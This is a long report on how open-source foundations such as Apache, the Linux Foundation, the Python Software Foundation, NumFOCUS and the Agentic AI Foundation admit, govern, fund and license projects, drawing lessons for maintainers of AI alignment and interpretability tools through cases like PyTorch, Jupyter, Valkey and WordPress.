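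The board usually notices missing reports or falling activity well before this, and a director may then hold a roll call to find out whether enough committee members are still willing to oversee the project. The February 2026 minutes record several such votes. BVal's roll call failed because none of the four committee members who replied voted yes. Web Services passed with three yes votes, four neutral and one no, and the directors discussed moving parts of it into healthier projects. Velocity also passed, and a director proposed asking again in six months. Libcloud had been a candidate for the Attic in November, but by February its developers were reviving it.

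Maintainers of alignment tools could copy Apache's way of retiring projects with little effort. A read-only interpretability library would still let someone rerun the experiments in an old paper, as long as the old models and the library's dependencies remained available. It would be much less useful for studying new models, since TransformerLens and similar libraries need regular work just to support them. A clear retirement notice would at least save a researcher from spending a week on a tool before finding out that nobody maintains it.

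### Predicting which podlings will graduate

Apache keeps its discussions and code changes public, so researchers have been able to study the Incubator in unusual detail. *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used records from 2003 to 2019 on 222 podlings, of which 176 had graduated and 46 had retired.

The researchers built two networks for every month of each podling's incubation. The email network links developers when one replies to another, and the code network links developers who changed the same source file that month. The researchers combined measures of these networks with simpler ones, such as the number of active developers and the longest gaps between commits, for 18 measures in all. They then trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on 80% of the podlings and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this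 ten times with different splits.

Given only the first eight months of a podling's history, the model predicted its outcome with 93% accuracy, but always predicting graduation would already have been right 79% of the time. In a test group of about 44 podlings, that strategy would make roughly nine mistakes and the model would make about three. The model therefore finds a real signal, but it comes from a small number of failed podlings.

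The researchers also examined podlings whose forecasts changed sharply. One was Etch, whose developers all came from one company. Commits stopped for almost a year, and the forecast chance of graduation fell from 79% to 19%. Then one developer sent an email about the project's future, others joined the discussion and drew up new objectives, and Etch eventually graduated.

AriaTosca, by contrast, retired even though its forecast had reached 96%. Its senior developers became busy with their day jobs and left. Newcomers submitted changes, but only a senior committer could accept them, and none did. This is probably the most instructive failure in the study for a small alignment tool, because the podling had a foundation's backing and willing contributors but no available maintainer with the authority to accept their work.

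Later work by overlapping research groups extends these results. *Exploring Apache Incubator Project Trajectories with APEX* (2022) presents a dashboard that shows podlings how their forecast changes, so they can respond to a downturn. Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, studied 253 podlings and used a language classifier to find statements about rules and governance in their emails. The podlings that graduated discussed these topics more, and their communities were already more socially active within the first three months.

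Ashok and colleagues then tested whether the patterns hold at other foundations. Their best model for Apache scored 95.6% on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases (a weighted F1 score), compared with about 69% for always predicting graduation. But it used data from the whole incubation period, so it was not an early forecast like the one from 2021. When they applied models trained on Apache podlings to the Eclipse Foundation, another host of open-source software, the scores fell to between 55% and 71%, below the roughly 83% for always predicting graduation there. Maintainers of an interpretability library therefore have little reason to trust an Apache-trained forecast of its future.

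### Why prediction does not show that incubation works

Every podling in these Apache datasets went through the Incubator, so we can't tell from the data how the same projects would have done outside it. Reviewers also turn away projects with weak communities, so a high graduation rate may be partly due to this screening.

The measures also overlap with the decision they predict. Apache wants active public discussion and several people doing the work, and the models count emails and active developers. A model may therefore be learning how the Incubator committee decides, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that graduates last longer. Some graduates end up in the Attic. In their 2022 paper, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume graduates last longer and that some retired podlings may continue elsewhere.

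Yin and colleagues derived advice for podlings from their 2021 model, but a factor that predicts graduation may not help a struggling project reach it. Commons RDF, one of the podlings they studied, had gone from 27 active developers to 11, and would later fall to 4. The advice for its early downturn included reducing the number of developers who commit code. Having fewer committers may well be associated with graduation across the whole dataset, perhaps because a focused core team helps. But it would have been strange advice for a podling that was losing developers and had to show three independent committers. The researchers warn that they ran no randomised experiments and that somebody should test any intervention before relying on it.

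Apache could hardly admit projects at random, but researchers could get better evidence by comparing projects it narrowly accepted with similar ones it told to wait. They could follow both groups for five years, including any projects that continued elsewhere. The dashboard would be easier to test, because Apache could send warnings to a random half of the podlings whose forecasts fell and see whether more of them recovered than in the other half.

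Another approach is to compare projects before and after they join a foundation. In 2020 IBM gave two of its toolkits to the Linux Foundation's AI umbrella. AI Fairness 360 measures and reduces bias in machine-learning models, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers attack their own models and defend them. Both are closely related to today's alignment tools, and their repositories predate the move, so they are possible candidates for this comparison.

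The number of people outside IBM who review changes and publish releases is more informative than the number of releases. IBM could keep paying the same developers to publish at the same pace, or could move them to other work for reasons unrelated to the foundation. If hardly anyone outside IBM reviews changes and publishes releases, the project still depends on IBM's budget, whoever owns the name. Comparing the two toolkits has one advantage, which is that they share the same donor, host and year. If one does much better than the other after the move, the change of host alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

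### Running the Apache test on a small interpretability library

Suppose a doctoral student and a colleague in the same lab write an interpretability library for one paper. They publish it on GitHub under a permissive licence, a few other groups try it, and the pair answer questions when they have time. The table shows how the library would probably fare at Apache.

| Requirement | Stage | Likely result |
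|---|---|---|
| A champion and willing mentors | Entry | Fails unless the authors can interest people at Apache |
| Stable, reusable code that others rely on | Entry | Fails soon after the paper, but may pass later |
| More than one person who can review and commit | Entry | Passes narrowly with two active authors, fails with one |
| Disclosure of ownership, dependencies and employers | Entry | Passes, once the authors find out whether their university owns the code |
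| Regular reports and approved releases | Incubation | Passes if the authors stay and the mentors supply votes |
| Three independent committers | Graduation | Fails |
| No single organisation vital to the project | Graduation | Fails |

The authors could fix the code and the documents with a few months of work. Finding a third committer from another institution is much harder, because a new paper helps an academic career more than maintaining someone else's library does. The student may also leave the field after graduating. In its lesson on proposals, Apache advises projects that rely on students or interns to build the committer list around people who will still be there when the course or grant ends.

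Mentors could fill the gap during incubation, when they can vote on releases, but after graduation a top-level project needs at least three active members on its own management committee, according to the Apache Software Foundation's guide for new graduates. Joining an existing Apache project would remove the need for a separate committee, but the authors would have to find one whose scope includes interpretability and whose members want to maintain the authors' code.

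An older library with users in many laboratories would do better on the entry test. TransformerLens, for instance, has continued through a change of lead developer and supports dozens of model architectures. Reviewers would still ask who besides the current lead could review a change and publish the next release.

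## Who decides once a project is inside

If TransformerLens joined a foundation, somebody would have to decide whether to merge an outsider's code supporting a new model family, and whether to spend $20,000 of donated money on a contractor. Somebody would also need the authority to replace the lead maintainer if that person stopped replying or drove contributors away. The four bodies give these decisions to quite different people.

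| Body | Merging a change | Spending money | Removing a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | The project's committers, subject to a veto on technical grounds | The foundation's board and officers | The board can replace a project's chair or its whole committee |
| Linux Foundation | The project's maintainers or technical committee | Usually a board of paying companies | Depends on the project's charter |
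| Python Software Foundation | Core developers, with the Steering Council above them | The foundation's board | Core developers can vote out council members |
| NumFOCUS | The project, under its own rules | The project for its own fund, the common board for the shared budget | The project, under its own rules |

### Individual votes at Apache

Apache gives votes to individuals, so a company cannot buy one. Existing members nominate committers who have done good work, then vote on whether to admit them. The Apache Software Foundation gained 45 members this way in fiscal 2026. Stein, in *How Open Source Governs Itself*, says that roughly 800 members vote each year, about two thirds of the membership, and stresses that no corporate sponsor influences the process. Stein was one of the nine directors that year, so he is not a disinterested source, but sponsors do not get a vote. Members who change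 jobs keep their votes, and their old employers do not get replacements.

Inside a project, committers merge changes, and a single valid veto, backed by a technical reason, blocks a change to the code. The veto matters most when the committers share an employer. If six of an evaluation tool's seven committers worked at one AI laboratory and wanted to change the scorer so that it counted fewer answers as deceptive, the seventh could stop them until they dealt with the objection. The seventh could also hold up good changes out of stubbornness, or might be too timid to argue with six colleagues.

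A company can employ the people who vote on a project, even when the votes belong to individuals. Apache checks an incubating project's independence before it graduates, but a company can later hire committers who qualified while working elsewhere. Their votes are formally their own, though their salaries and working hours depend on the company.

Apache projects have fewer quarrels over money because the foundation doesn't pay people to write code. It would give little help to a library whose main problem is paying its maintainer. Leadership also depends less on one person than in many small projects. Each project's chair is an officer of the foundation, whom the board can replace, so a founder who brings a tool to Apache gives up any claim to run it for life.

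Some projects find these rules too demanding. Project Jupyter makes the notebooks in which many researchers write and run code. When it considered joining Apache, its Executive Council concluded that the project would have to change its licence, put "Apache" in front of its name and drastically alter its governance and communication channels (Project Jupyter, 2024).

### Company votes at the Linux Foundation

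Jupyter chose the Linux Foundation, which let it keep its existing leadership. The project, with its trademarks and domain names, moved to LF Charities, the Linux Foundation's 501(c)(3) arm. A separate body, the Jupyter Foundation, collects money from companies and is part of the Linux Foundation itself, a 501(c)(6).

A governing board controls that money. According to the Linux Foundation's *Jupyter Foundation to support Project Jupyter's software, standards and services*, member companies' representatives sit on it with the project's Executive Council. The first premier members included Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Bloomberg. In the usual Linux Foundation model, each premier member gets a seat and the general members share one. Jupyter's own Executive Council and Software Steering Council keep control of the project, and the Executive Council also decides how to use the charitable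 money.

With several rivals on the board, no single company can easily buy control of the project. The board offers less protection when the companies want the same thing. If they fund a release engineer but not a teaching tool, the software will shift towards what companies need, even though nobody has voted on the code. A board member can also have ties to both a company and the project. Project Jupyter's *Jupyter Foundation* lists Brian Granger, one of Jupyter's founders, as the board member from AWS.

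The host keeps some power too. *The Jupyter Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* requires the governing board to get approval from its host, the Linux Foundation, before amending its charter. This makes it harder for members to rewrite the rules in their own favour, provided the Linux Foundation is willing to refuse companies that pay it.

A charter also does little to stop a founder who can move the code. CHAOSS is a Linux Foundation project that develops measures of open-source community health. According to CHAOSS (2026), its co-founder Sean Goggins moved the Augur software from its GitHub organisation to a separate one, AugurLabs, in March 2026 without involving Augur's other maintainers. CHAOSS says Goggins believed that recent governance changes threatened his ownership of the project and his ability to apply for grants for his university research.

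Academics who write interpretability libraries could easily have the same worry, since their jobs may depend on grants for work they can call their own. A project can settle in advance who may use its name in a grant application, and it can make sure that no one person's account can move the repository. CHAOSS had a governing board for years before holding its first board election in 2026.

### Two elected bodies for Python

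Python's founder, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on the language under the half-joking title "Benevolent Dictator for Life" until he stepped down in 2018. The core developers then set up an elected Steering Council of five. Core developers merge ordinary changes themselves, while the council can accept or reject written proposals for larger changes to the language. Durbin (2025), announcing the council for the 2026 term, reported that 74 of 106 eligible voters cast ballots.

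PEP 13, the document that sets the council's rules, allows at most two of its five members to work for the same employer. Core developers can remove a member, or the whole council, if two thirds of those voting express no confidence. The council can remove a core developer in exceptional circumstances, which also takes a two-thirds majority, or four of the five members.

A different electorate chooses the Python Software Foundation's board, which handles money and staff. Foundation members vote for directors, whether or not they write the language's code. They filled four seats in the 2025 election (*2025 Board election results*, 2025). The foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Feb. 11, 2026* (2026) record eleven votes on a routine resolution. The finance manager, senior accountant and security staff also attended.

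Even good relations with every director would not give a sponsor a vote on a language feature. The weakness is that the council depends on an organisation it doesn't control for paid help, and the board may pay for work that the council never accepts. Discipline is also split between two bodies. The Python Software Foundation's *Announcing 2024 PSF Board Election* (2024) reported that members had approved bylaw changes giving the board more options to enforce the code of conduct, but foundation membership is separate from the right to merge code.

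A small alignment project could adopt the employer limit, but it should express it as a proportion of seats rather than a fixed number, because two people from the same laboratory are a minority on a council of five but a majority on a council of three.

### NumFOCUS and its projects

NumFOCUS largely leaves each sponsored project to govern itself. One project can elect its leaders while another lets existing leaders choose new ones. This suits scientific software projects with settled ways of working, but NumFOCUS has little say if a project's rules provide no way to remove a bad leader.

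Most documented trouble has been about the common board and the services it oversees. NumFOCUS acknowledges in its election repository that it historically had no formal process for recruiting and admitting board members. In *2018 Board of Directors Selection Process Challenges*, it apologised to people who had raised concerns about that year's selection. It also admitted that recent board minutes were not public and promised to post them within weeks.

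Jupyter's departure in 2024 was more serious because Jupyter was one of NumFOCUS's best-known projects. In its proposal of 5 March, Project Jupyter argued that it needed more legal, accounting, fundraising and event support than NumFOCUS could offer. Its Executive Council wanted to raise $1–2 million a year but was spending much of its time on operations. It also wanted to hire full-time staff, whom it had previously employed through universities.

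At a NumFOCUS town hall in February, board member Katrina Riehl had called the last few years challenging and said the board lacked the time and money to do what people asked. She hoped that new governance would ease the shortage of time and that a planned 501(c)(6) arm would help with money. NumFOCUS's notes also record that in 11 years it had always met its budget and never been in the red. The two accounts are compatible, because an organisation can balance its budget for a decade by doing less than its largest projects need.

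At a board meeting three days after the proposal, NumFOCUS's directors planned a blog post about Jupyter and postponed discussion of both the new governance and the 501(c)(6), according to the minutes (*08 March 2024*, 2024).

Leaving NumFOCUS required a vote of Jupyter's Executive Council and Software Steering Council, followed by 60 days' notice. Project Jupyter's *Meeting notes from 2024* (2024) record on 1 October that the transfer was 13 days past the 60-day mark and had run into "ongoing complications". The transfer did go through, and the Linux Foundation thanked NumFOCUS in *LF Charities Welcomes Project Jupyter, Expanding Role in Data Science*. A project that can take its name elsewhere has a remedy when it loses an argument with its host, though the maintainers of a two-person library would find months of negotiation much harder than Jupyter did.

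NumFOCUS gave its projects more say. NumFOCUS's *22 May 2024* (2024) records the board's decision to create a technical steering committee of seven, elected by the community, alongside its administrative board. Candidates should come from sponsored or affiliated projects, according to NumFOCUS's *Election process*. Under the plan presented at the town hall, every sponsored project would have the same number of votes, so a small sponsored interpretability library would have as many as pandas. Affiliated projects would each have fewer.

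The committee's powers took longer to establish. NumFOCUS minutes from June 2025 show that the committee still needed a charter more than a year after the vote to create it. One member proposed moving the organisation's blog off Medium but was unsure whether that fell within the committee's jurisdiction. By November the committee at least had a place in the budget process. NumFOCUS's *19 November 2025* (2025) schedules the budget to go to the finance committee and the projects' elected technical committee for review on 24 November, and to the administrative board for the deciding vote on 3 December.

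NumFOCUS's *17 December 2025* (2025) reports the latest disagreement, in which projects were "pushing back" on new procedures that came with a change of personnel. NumFOCUS had found "numerous gaps" in its policies, hired a specialist in nonprofit law and begun auditing its contracts. It wanted projects to understand that it was trying to comply with tax law and reduce risk. The minutes don't give the projects' reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they objected to the rules or to how NumFOCUS introduced them.

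### What happened when Meta gave up PyTorch

Almost all of this evidence consists of rules and anecdotes, but for PyTorch there is a measurement of what happened to contributions when one company gave up sole control.

Meta developed PyTorch and directed it until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. PyTorch described its business governance until then as "fairly unstructured". Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named a first board with representatives of AMD, AWS, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The transfer changed who could set the project's direction but did not affect outsiders' right to use the code, which was open source before and after.

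In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) use PyTorch's transfer from Meta to test the economic idea of hold-up. A chip maker spends money to make PyTorch run well on its chips. If Meta later dropped support for those chips, much of that work would be worthless, so a cautious chip maker invests less. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch faces less risk, because it uses commands shared by all users, which Meta is unlikely to change much. Shared control should therefore encourage investment by chip makers more than by application developers.

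The study covers 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. Of these, 1,402 worked for Meta, 569 worked for other companies, and the rest had a university affiliation or none that the researchers could identify. The researchers identified employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. They recorded whether each person contributed code each month, and how much.

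They then compared changes between groups, a method known as difference-in-differences. The transfer affected everyone contributing to PyTorch, so the researchers used three imperfect comparison groups: contributors without a known company, companies that don't make chips, and outside companies' contributors to TensorFlow, Google's competing framework. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies had heard about the plan privately.

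The study's regression coefficients give the following chances that a contributor was active in a given month.

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meta | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Cloud and application companies | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle report the increase as 25.7% for all outside companies and 47.1% for chip makers, with a fall of 12.1% for cloud and application companies. Unusually, they divide the change by the later level instead of the earlier one, and their figure for chip makers also includes a difference that existed before the transfer. Measured from the starting level, the same coefficients imply a rise of about 35% for all outside companies, a doubling for chip makers and a fall of about 11% for cloud and application companies.

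The increase for chip makers is the more reliable result because it is statistically significant against both PyTorch comparison groups, whereas the later increase for outside companies as a whole is not. ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and might have made all chip makers more interested in AI software, but they showed no similar relative increase on TensorFlow. Google counts as a chip maker here because nearly all its contributions concerned its own chips. Nvidia was the exception and contributed less, perhaps because its chips were already so popular that nobody could realistically drop support for them.

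Board seats don't explain the pattern. The increase came from chip makers that had no seat on the first board, while Microsoft and Amazon, which had seats from the start, did not contribute more.

Meta's activity rose to 15.8% during the transition, then fell sharply to about its starting level. Whether it ended below its earlier trend depends on the starting date. Several experienced Meta contributors stopped contributing just before the announcement. Because Meta's employees wrote over 70% of the changes in this period, the drop in their activity offset most of what outsiders added, and the project gained little or nothing overall.

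The researchers divided the code into 158 areas and looked at how each group's contributions changed. Within an area, outside companies' contributions tended to rise and fall with Meta's, so outsiders did not take over the work that Meta dropped.

The transfer also left Meta in control of merging code, one of the most important powers over the project. Meta runs its own products from an internal copy of PyTorch that it keeps in sync with the public one, and as of July 2024, nearly two years after the transfer, only Meta employees could complete a merge. A company with a vote on the governing board still needed someone at Meta to merge its changes.

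The study covers only one very large project, PyTorch. It counts contributions but doesn't measure their quality or whether users trusted PyTorch more afterwards. Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, although the finding of almost no net gain doesn't favor the foundation.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study. The closest earlier evidence is O'Mahony and Karp's work on IBM's Eclipse, a programming tool. Yue and Nagle cite it as showing that outside companies became more deeply involved once governance was clear and collective. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines companies' commercial motives for giving AI software away, including to foundations, which is a different question from what happens afterwards.

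### What a laboratory that gives away a safety tool should expect

Suppose an AI laboratory gives a foundation the framework it uses to test models for deception. Companies whose products have to connect to the framework, such as a firm that sells secure environments for running AI agents, would be most like PyTorch's chip makers. They might well contribute more once the laboratory could no longer drop support for their products. A university group that only runs the tests is more like an application developer, and the PyTorch case gives little reason to expect more code from it.

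Losing the laboratory's own engineers would be the bigger worry. If they write most of the code and the laboratory moves them to other work, the tool may decline even as its governance improves. A laboratory that wants the tool to last should therefore commit staff time for a year or two after donating it, and train outside maintainers before it starts to withdraw its staff.

It should also hand over the power to merge. With PyTorch, companies mostly wanted their hardware to keep working, and they could tolerate Meta's control of merges as long as it did. A rival laboratory whose model is about to get a bad score has more reason to care who can edit the scorer. A foundation board with ten companies on it wouldn't reassure that rival much if the original laboratory's employees still approved every change. Anthropic went further with Petri by handing its development to Meridian Labs.

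Credibility is probably the main reason to give away an alignment research tool, and contribution counts don't measure it. A transfer that brought in no new code could still be worthwhile if regulators and competitors began to accept the tool's results.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

AI companies tried the Linux Foundation's model again in December 2025 with the Agentic AI Foundation, this time for software that AI agents use. It started with three donated projects, none of which is an alignment tool. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Block, a payments company, gave goose, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a simple file format developers use to leave instructions for coding agents.

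Votes follow dues. The price list of the Agentic AI Foundation sets these rates:

| Tier | Dues | Say in decisions |
|---|---:|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $370,000 | Full voting rights and a technical committee seat |
| Gold | $220,000 | May nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $10,000–$95,000, by number of employees | May nominate committee representatives |
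| Associate | Not listed | No vote and no board representation |

Existing members of the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 less. mcpowered's *Agentic AI Foundation*, an unofficial site, lists the eight Platinum members as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even at the lower rate, they owe $2.8 million together. No single company can outvote the other seven, but because Platinum membership is limited to eight, a ninth company can't buy an equal place.

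The Agentic AI Foundation says its governing board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch the meetings or the recordings. The board also set up seven working groups, including ones on accuracy and reliability, on security and privacy, and on risk and regulation. Gold members can also join the working groups and technical committees.

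The technical committee decides which projects to admit, but it doesn't control their code. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction when it joined, so changes to the protocol still go through them. The companies on the board decide on the shared budget and can favour one project over another without changing either one's code. Platinum members therefore have substantial influence over the foundation but only indirect influence over MCP, at least as long as its maintainers stay independent of them.

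In February, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold members, 79 new Silver members and a governing board chair, David Nalley, who works for AWS and is also a member of Apache. By 18 May it had 190 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The newcomers included universities, government agencies and national laboratories. An Agentic AI Foundation recruitment notice offers new members the chance to "shape the agenda", but most members don't have their own board seat.

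An evaluation framework that applied to join would first need a committee's approval. At least five of the eight companies on that committee build large AI models. They might judge the framework fairly, but they would be deciding whether to admit a tool that could embarrass them. A nonprofit that tests models and has fewer than 100 employees could pay $10,000 for a Silver membership and nominate someone to a committee. If it joined as an Associate instead, it would have no vote on whether to admit the framework.

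## Names, copyright and licences

A company or maintainer who loses a vote inside a foundation can leave with a copy of the code but usually cannot use the project's name, because separate rights cover the code and the name.

Copyright covers the code itself. It exists as soon as people write the code, and it belongs to them or, often, to their employers. New Media Rights describes it as control over copying and over derivative works, which are new works that use the old one. A licence is the copyright owner's permission to copy the code or make derivative works, and an open-source licence gives that permission to everybody in advance. A trademark is a name, logo or symbol that identifies whose product something is. Its owner can stop other people from using it in ways that would confuse customers.

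An open-source licence lets anyone copy an auditing tool, rewrite half of it and publish the result under a new name. Publishing it under the old name would suggest that it came from the original maintainers. NumFOCUS's *Trademark Guidelines* point out that, because an open licence allows unlimited changes, the owner of the name can't be sure that a changed copy under the same name won't mislead people. Section 6 of the Apache License explicitly withholds permission to use the owner's names and trademarks, except for customary use in describing where the software came from. The MIT licence grants no trademark rights either.

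Anyone may still use a trademark to refer to the product it names, which lawyers call nominative use. The Apache Software Foundation gives three conditions: the product is hard to identify without its name, the user takes no more of the mark than necessary, and nothing suggests that the owner endorses the user. A researcher can therefore publish a paper showing that Petri misses a certain kind of lie, and call the tool Petri, even if the name's owner dislikes the result.

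### What the four bodies allow

| Body | Who owns the names | Modified versions | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | The foundation, for every project | Need a name of their own | Generally not in software product names |
| Linux Foundation | Usually the foundation, but Linus Torvalds owns "Linux" | May use a mark only if they meet its requirements | "For" or "compatible with" the project, not as part of a product name |
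| NumFOCUS | NumFOCUS, for its sponsored projects | May say that they derive from the project, without its logo | Needs approval in advance |
| Python Software Foundation | The foundation, for "Python", "PyCon" and "PyLadies" | Must clearly indicate the changes | Needs approval in advance for product and company names |

NumFOCUS has the broadest rule on commercial use. Read literally, it would require a company to ask before mentioning pandas in an advertisement. But a trademark policy only describes what the owner will accept without complaint, and the law on nominative use applies regardless of the policy. NumFOCUS itself lets people write "Jill's software for pandas", though not "Jill's pandas software".

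The Python Software Foundation (2023) calls its approach very liberal and says it aims to promote Python, not to gain a commercial advantage. Its *PSF Trademark Usage Policy* gives sponsors and members no preferential treatment. An alignment tool would need that rule more than a programming language does, because its biggest donor could easily be a company that wants to advertise a score.

The Apache Software Foundation tries to settle ownership before a project enters. Sometimes a company offers its code but keeps a registered trademark and proposes a different name for the incubating project. Apache then has to judge whether the new name is distinct enough from the trademark. An AI laboratory that donated an auditing tool but kept the brand for a paid service would raise the same problem.

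At the Apache Software Foundation, a project's own committee is the first to deal with misuse of the project's name. In its instructions, the foundation asks committers to check whether the use is really nominative, as reviews and benchmarks often are, even uncomplimentary ones. If there is a problem, a committee member sends a polite email that doesn't mention lawyers. Serious or deliberate cases go to the foundation's brand committee. Apache doesn't discuss enforcement publicly, so outsiders can't tell how often these emails resolve the problem.

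The Python Software Foundation asks people to report misuse to its trademark committee rather than approach the offender themselves. It warns that an owner who doesn't police a trademark may lose it. In 2013 Veber, a small British hosting company, tried to register "Python" for its cloud services. The foundation rallied the Python community, and Veber withdrew its application and agreed to rebrand, according to *The Python trademark dispute*. Two maintainers of an interpretability library would have the same legal argument, but they would have nobody to answer the lawyers' letters and far fewer people to rally.

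### What contributors sign

People who contribute to a project keep the copyright in what they wrote unless they agree otherwise. A project with 60 contributors may have 60 copyright owners, plus some employers who don't know they own copyright in it.

The Apache Software Foundation requires every committer to sign a contributor licence agreement. Committers keep their copyright and give the foundation a broad, permanent licence to use the code and to pass that right on. A company that donates code signs a Software Grant, which doesn't transfer the copyright either. The Python Software Foundation has contribution agreements too, and its *Legal & Policies* page links to a form for organisations.

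Copyright assignment makes the recipient the owner of the contributed code. The Free Software Foundation, which supports the GNU operating system, has long asked for it on some GNU programs. A single owner can sue infringers and change the licence without asking anyone, so contributors have to trust whoever will be running the organisation in twenty years. The Linux kernel project only requires contributors to add a line to each change certifying that they have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence.

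Ownership problems in alignment tools often involve code written by doctoral students or laboratory employees, because their university or company may own it. If contributors must sign an agreement, someone has to ask who owns the code before it is merged.

When many people hold copyright in a project, changing its licence later can be very hard. Suppose those 60 people wrote an interpretability library under the GNU GPL, which lets people distribute modified versions only under the same licence. The maintainers now want to switch to the MIT licence so that AI companies can include the library in closed-source tools they distribute. Without contributor agreements, they need permission from all 60 owners. If 55 agree, two refuse and three no longer answer email, the maintainers have to remove or rewrite the work of the other five. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption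 library whose old licence also barred relicensing, had to contact nearly 400 contributors. It announced its plan in 2015 and released the first version under the Apache License in 2021.

Permissive licences give contributors little protection against a later change to stricter terms. The MIT licence lets anyone put existing code into a product with stricter terms. The organisation behind an MIT-licensed framework such as Inspect could release future versions under a restrictive licence without asking any outside contributor, but it could not take back the versions it had already published.

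### From Redis to Valkey

The company behind Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, changed the software's licence on 20 March 2024. Redis had been under a permissive BSD licence, and in 2018 the company had publicly assured users that it would remain so. The new terms stopped cloud companies from selling future versions as a competing service.

The company Redis owned the project's name, so developers who wanted to continue under the old licence had to choose a different name. They copied Redis 7.2.4 and called it PlaceholderKV for a few days. On 28 March 2024 the Linux Foundation announced that it would host the project as Valkey, with support from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. Redis added an open-source licence as an option again in May 2025, but Valkey continued because it had its own releases and users by then.

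The BSD licence lets Redis use Valkey's new code, but Valkey can't use new Redis code without accepting the Redis terms. Moving to a foundation didn't change this. A company can still build a closed product from Valkey's code, though the Linux Foundation can stop it from calling that product Valkey.

OpenSearch took longer to reach a foundation. Amazon started it in 2021, after Elastic changed the licence of its search engine, Elasticsearch. Users who switched to OpenSearch were still relying on software controlled by one company until September 2024, when a new body under the Linux Foundation took over the project.

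Valkey could start so quickly because large companies depended on the software and already employed people who knew the code. Anyone could fork an interpretability library with 40 academic users just as freely, but the fork would be much less likely to find maintainers. After a fork, the two versions of an evaluation framework may also begin to score the same answers differently, a problem that databases don't have.

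### WordPress and WP Engine

A nonprofit owns the name WordPress, but this did not keep the name out of a commercial fight.

WordPress is open-source software for building websites. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg runs Automattic, whose businesses compete with WP Engine, which hosts WordPress sites. Courthouse News' *WPEngine dodges most of dismissal bid in WordPress licensing fight* notes that Mullenweg also originally owned the WordPress trademark. Automattic transferred it to the charitable WordPress Foundation in 2010. WP Engine alleges that control immediately returned to Automattic through an exclusive, royalty-free licence, according to Villpress' *WP Engine Accuses Automattic of Plotting Royalty Demands on 10 Hosting Firms*. When the dispute with WP Engine began in 2024, Mullenweg was also one of the foundation's three directors. He has said that he personally owns WordPress.org, the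 site that supplies updates and plugins (add-ons) to WordPress installations.

Mullenweg demanded 8% of WP Engine's monthly gross revenue as a royalty for the WordPress brand, according to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*. He argued that WP Engine gave too little back to the open-source project. WP Engine refused to pay. On 25 September 2024 WordPress.org cut off WP Engine's access, and its customers had to update their plugins by hand or find another source, according to WP Engine's timeline, *Ensuring Stability and Security*. In October WordPress.org took over the directory entry for Advanced Custom Fields, a plugin that WP Engine maintained, and moved users to a version called Secure Custom Fields.

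WP Engine lost access to an update service, which the licence doesn't entitle anyone to, but it kept its right under the licence to run and copy WordPress. The plugin's open licence likewise allowed WordPress.org to publish a changed copy under a new name. Unusually, WordPress.org also sent the copy to people who had installed the original, which it could do because it ran the directory.

WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg on 2 October 2024. That December, federal judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered them to restore WP Engine's access while the case continued. According to Courthouse News, Automattic's lawyer had warned the court that WP Engine's reasoning would let anyone who received a trademark owner's demand letter call it extortion.

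In September 2025 Martínez-Olguín dismissed the antitrust and attempted extortion claims but let others proceed, including defamation. She also ruled that WP Engine could raise trademark misuse only as a defence, according to Search Engine Journal. The following month Automattic countersued for trademark infringement. Automattic's *Defending Open Source* (2025) accepts that WP Engine's early use of the name was largely nominative, but accuses it of abusing the name later, under private-equity ownership. WP Engine replied that it uses the name as the whole industry does, and asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims.

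WP Engine brought back its antitrust claims in October 2025 in a second amended complaint, adding facts from evidence it had obtained in the lawsuit. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in February, repeated the monopolisation claim and alleged that Mullenweg had planned similar royalty demands on ten other hosting companies. Montti (2026) reported in September, in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*, that the antitrust claims had survived this time, though he also counted seven wins for Automattic.

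The two sides have also fought over deleted messages. In April 2026 a magistrate judge found it plausible that Mullenweg had deleted relevant documents or let others delete them, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*. By October the judge was leaning against penalties because he saw too little proof to find that anyone had destroyed evidence, according to *Judge Says He’s Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine’s Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026).

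The lawsuit has meanwhile split Automattic. In September its board voted to put Mullenweg on leave. He was back in charge about 33 hours later, and several directors then left, according to *WordPress Owner Automattic's Board Reportedly Purged After Failed 'Coup' Against CEO* (McKay, 2026). *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) describes months of conflict within the company over the antitrust case.

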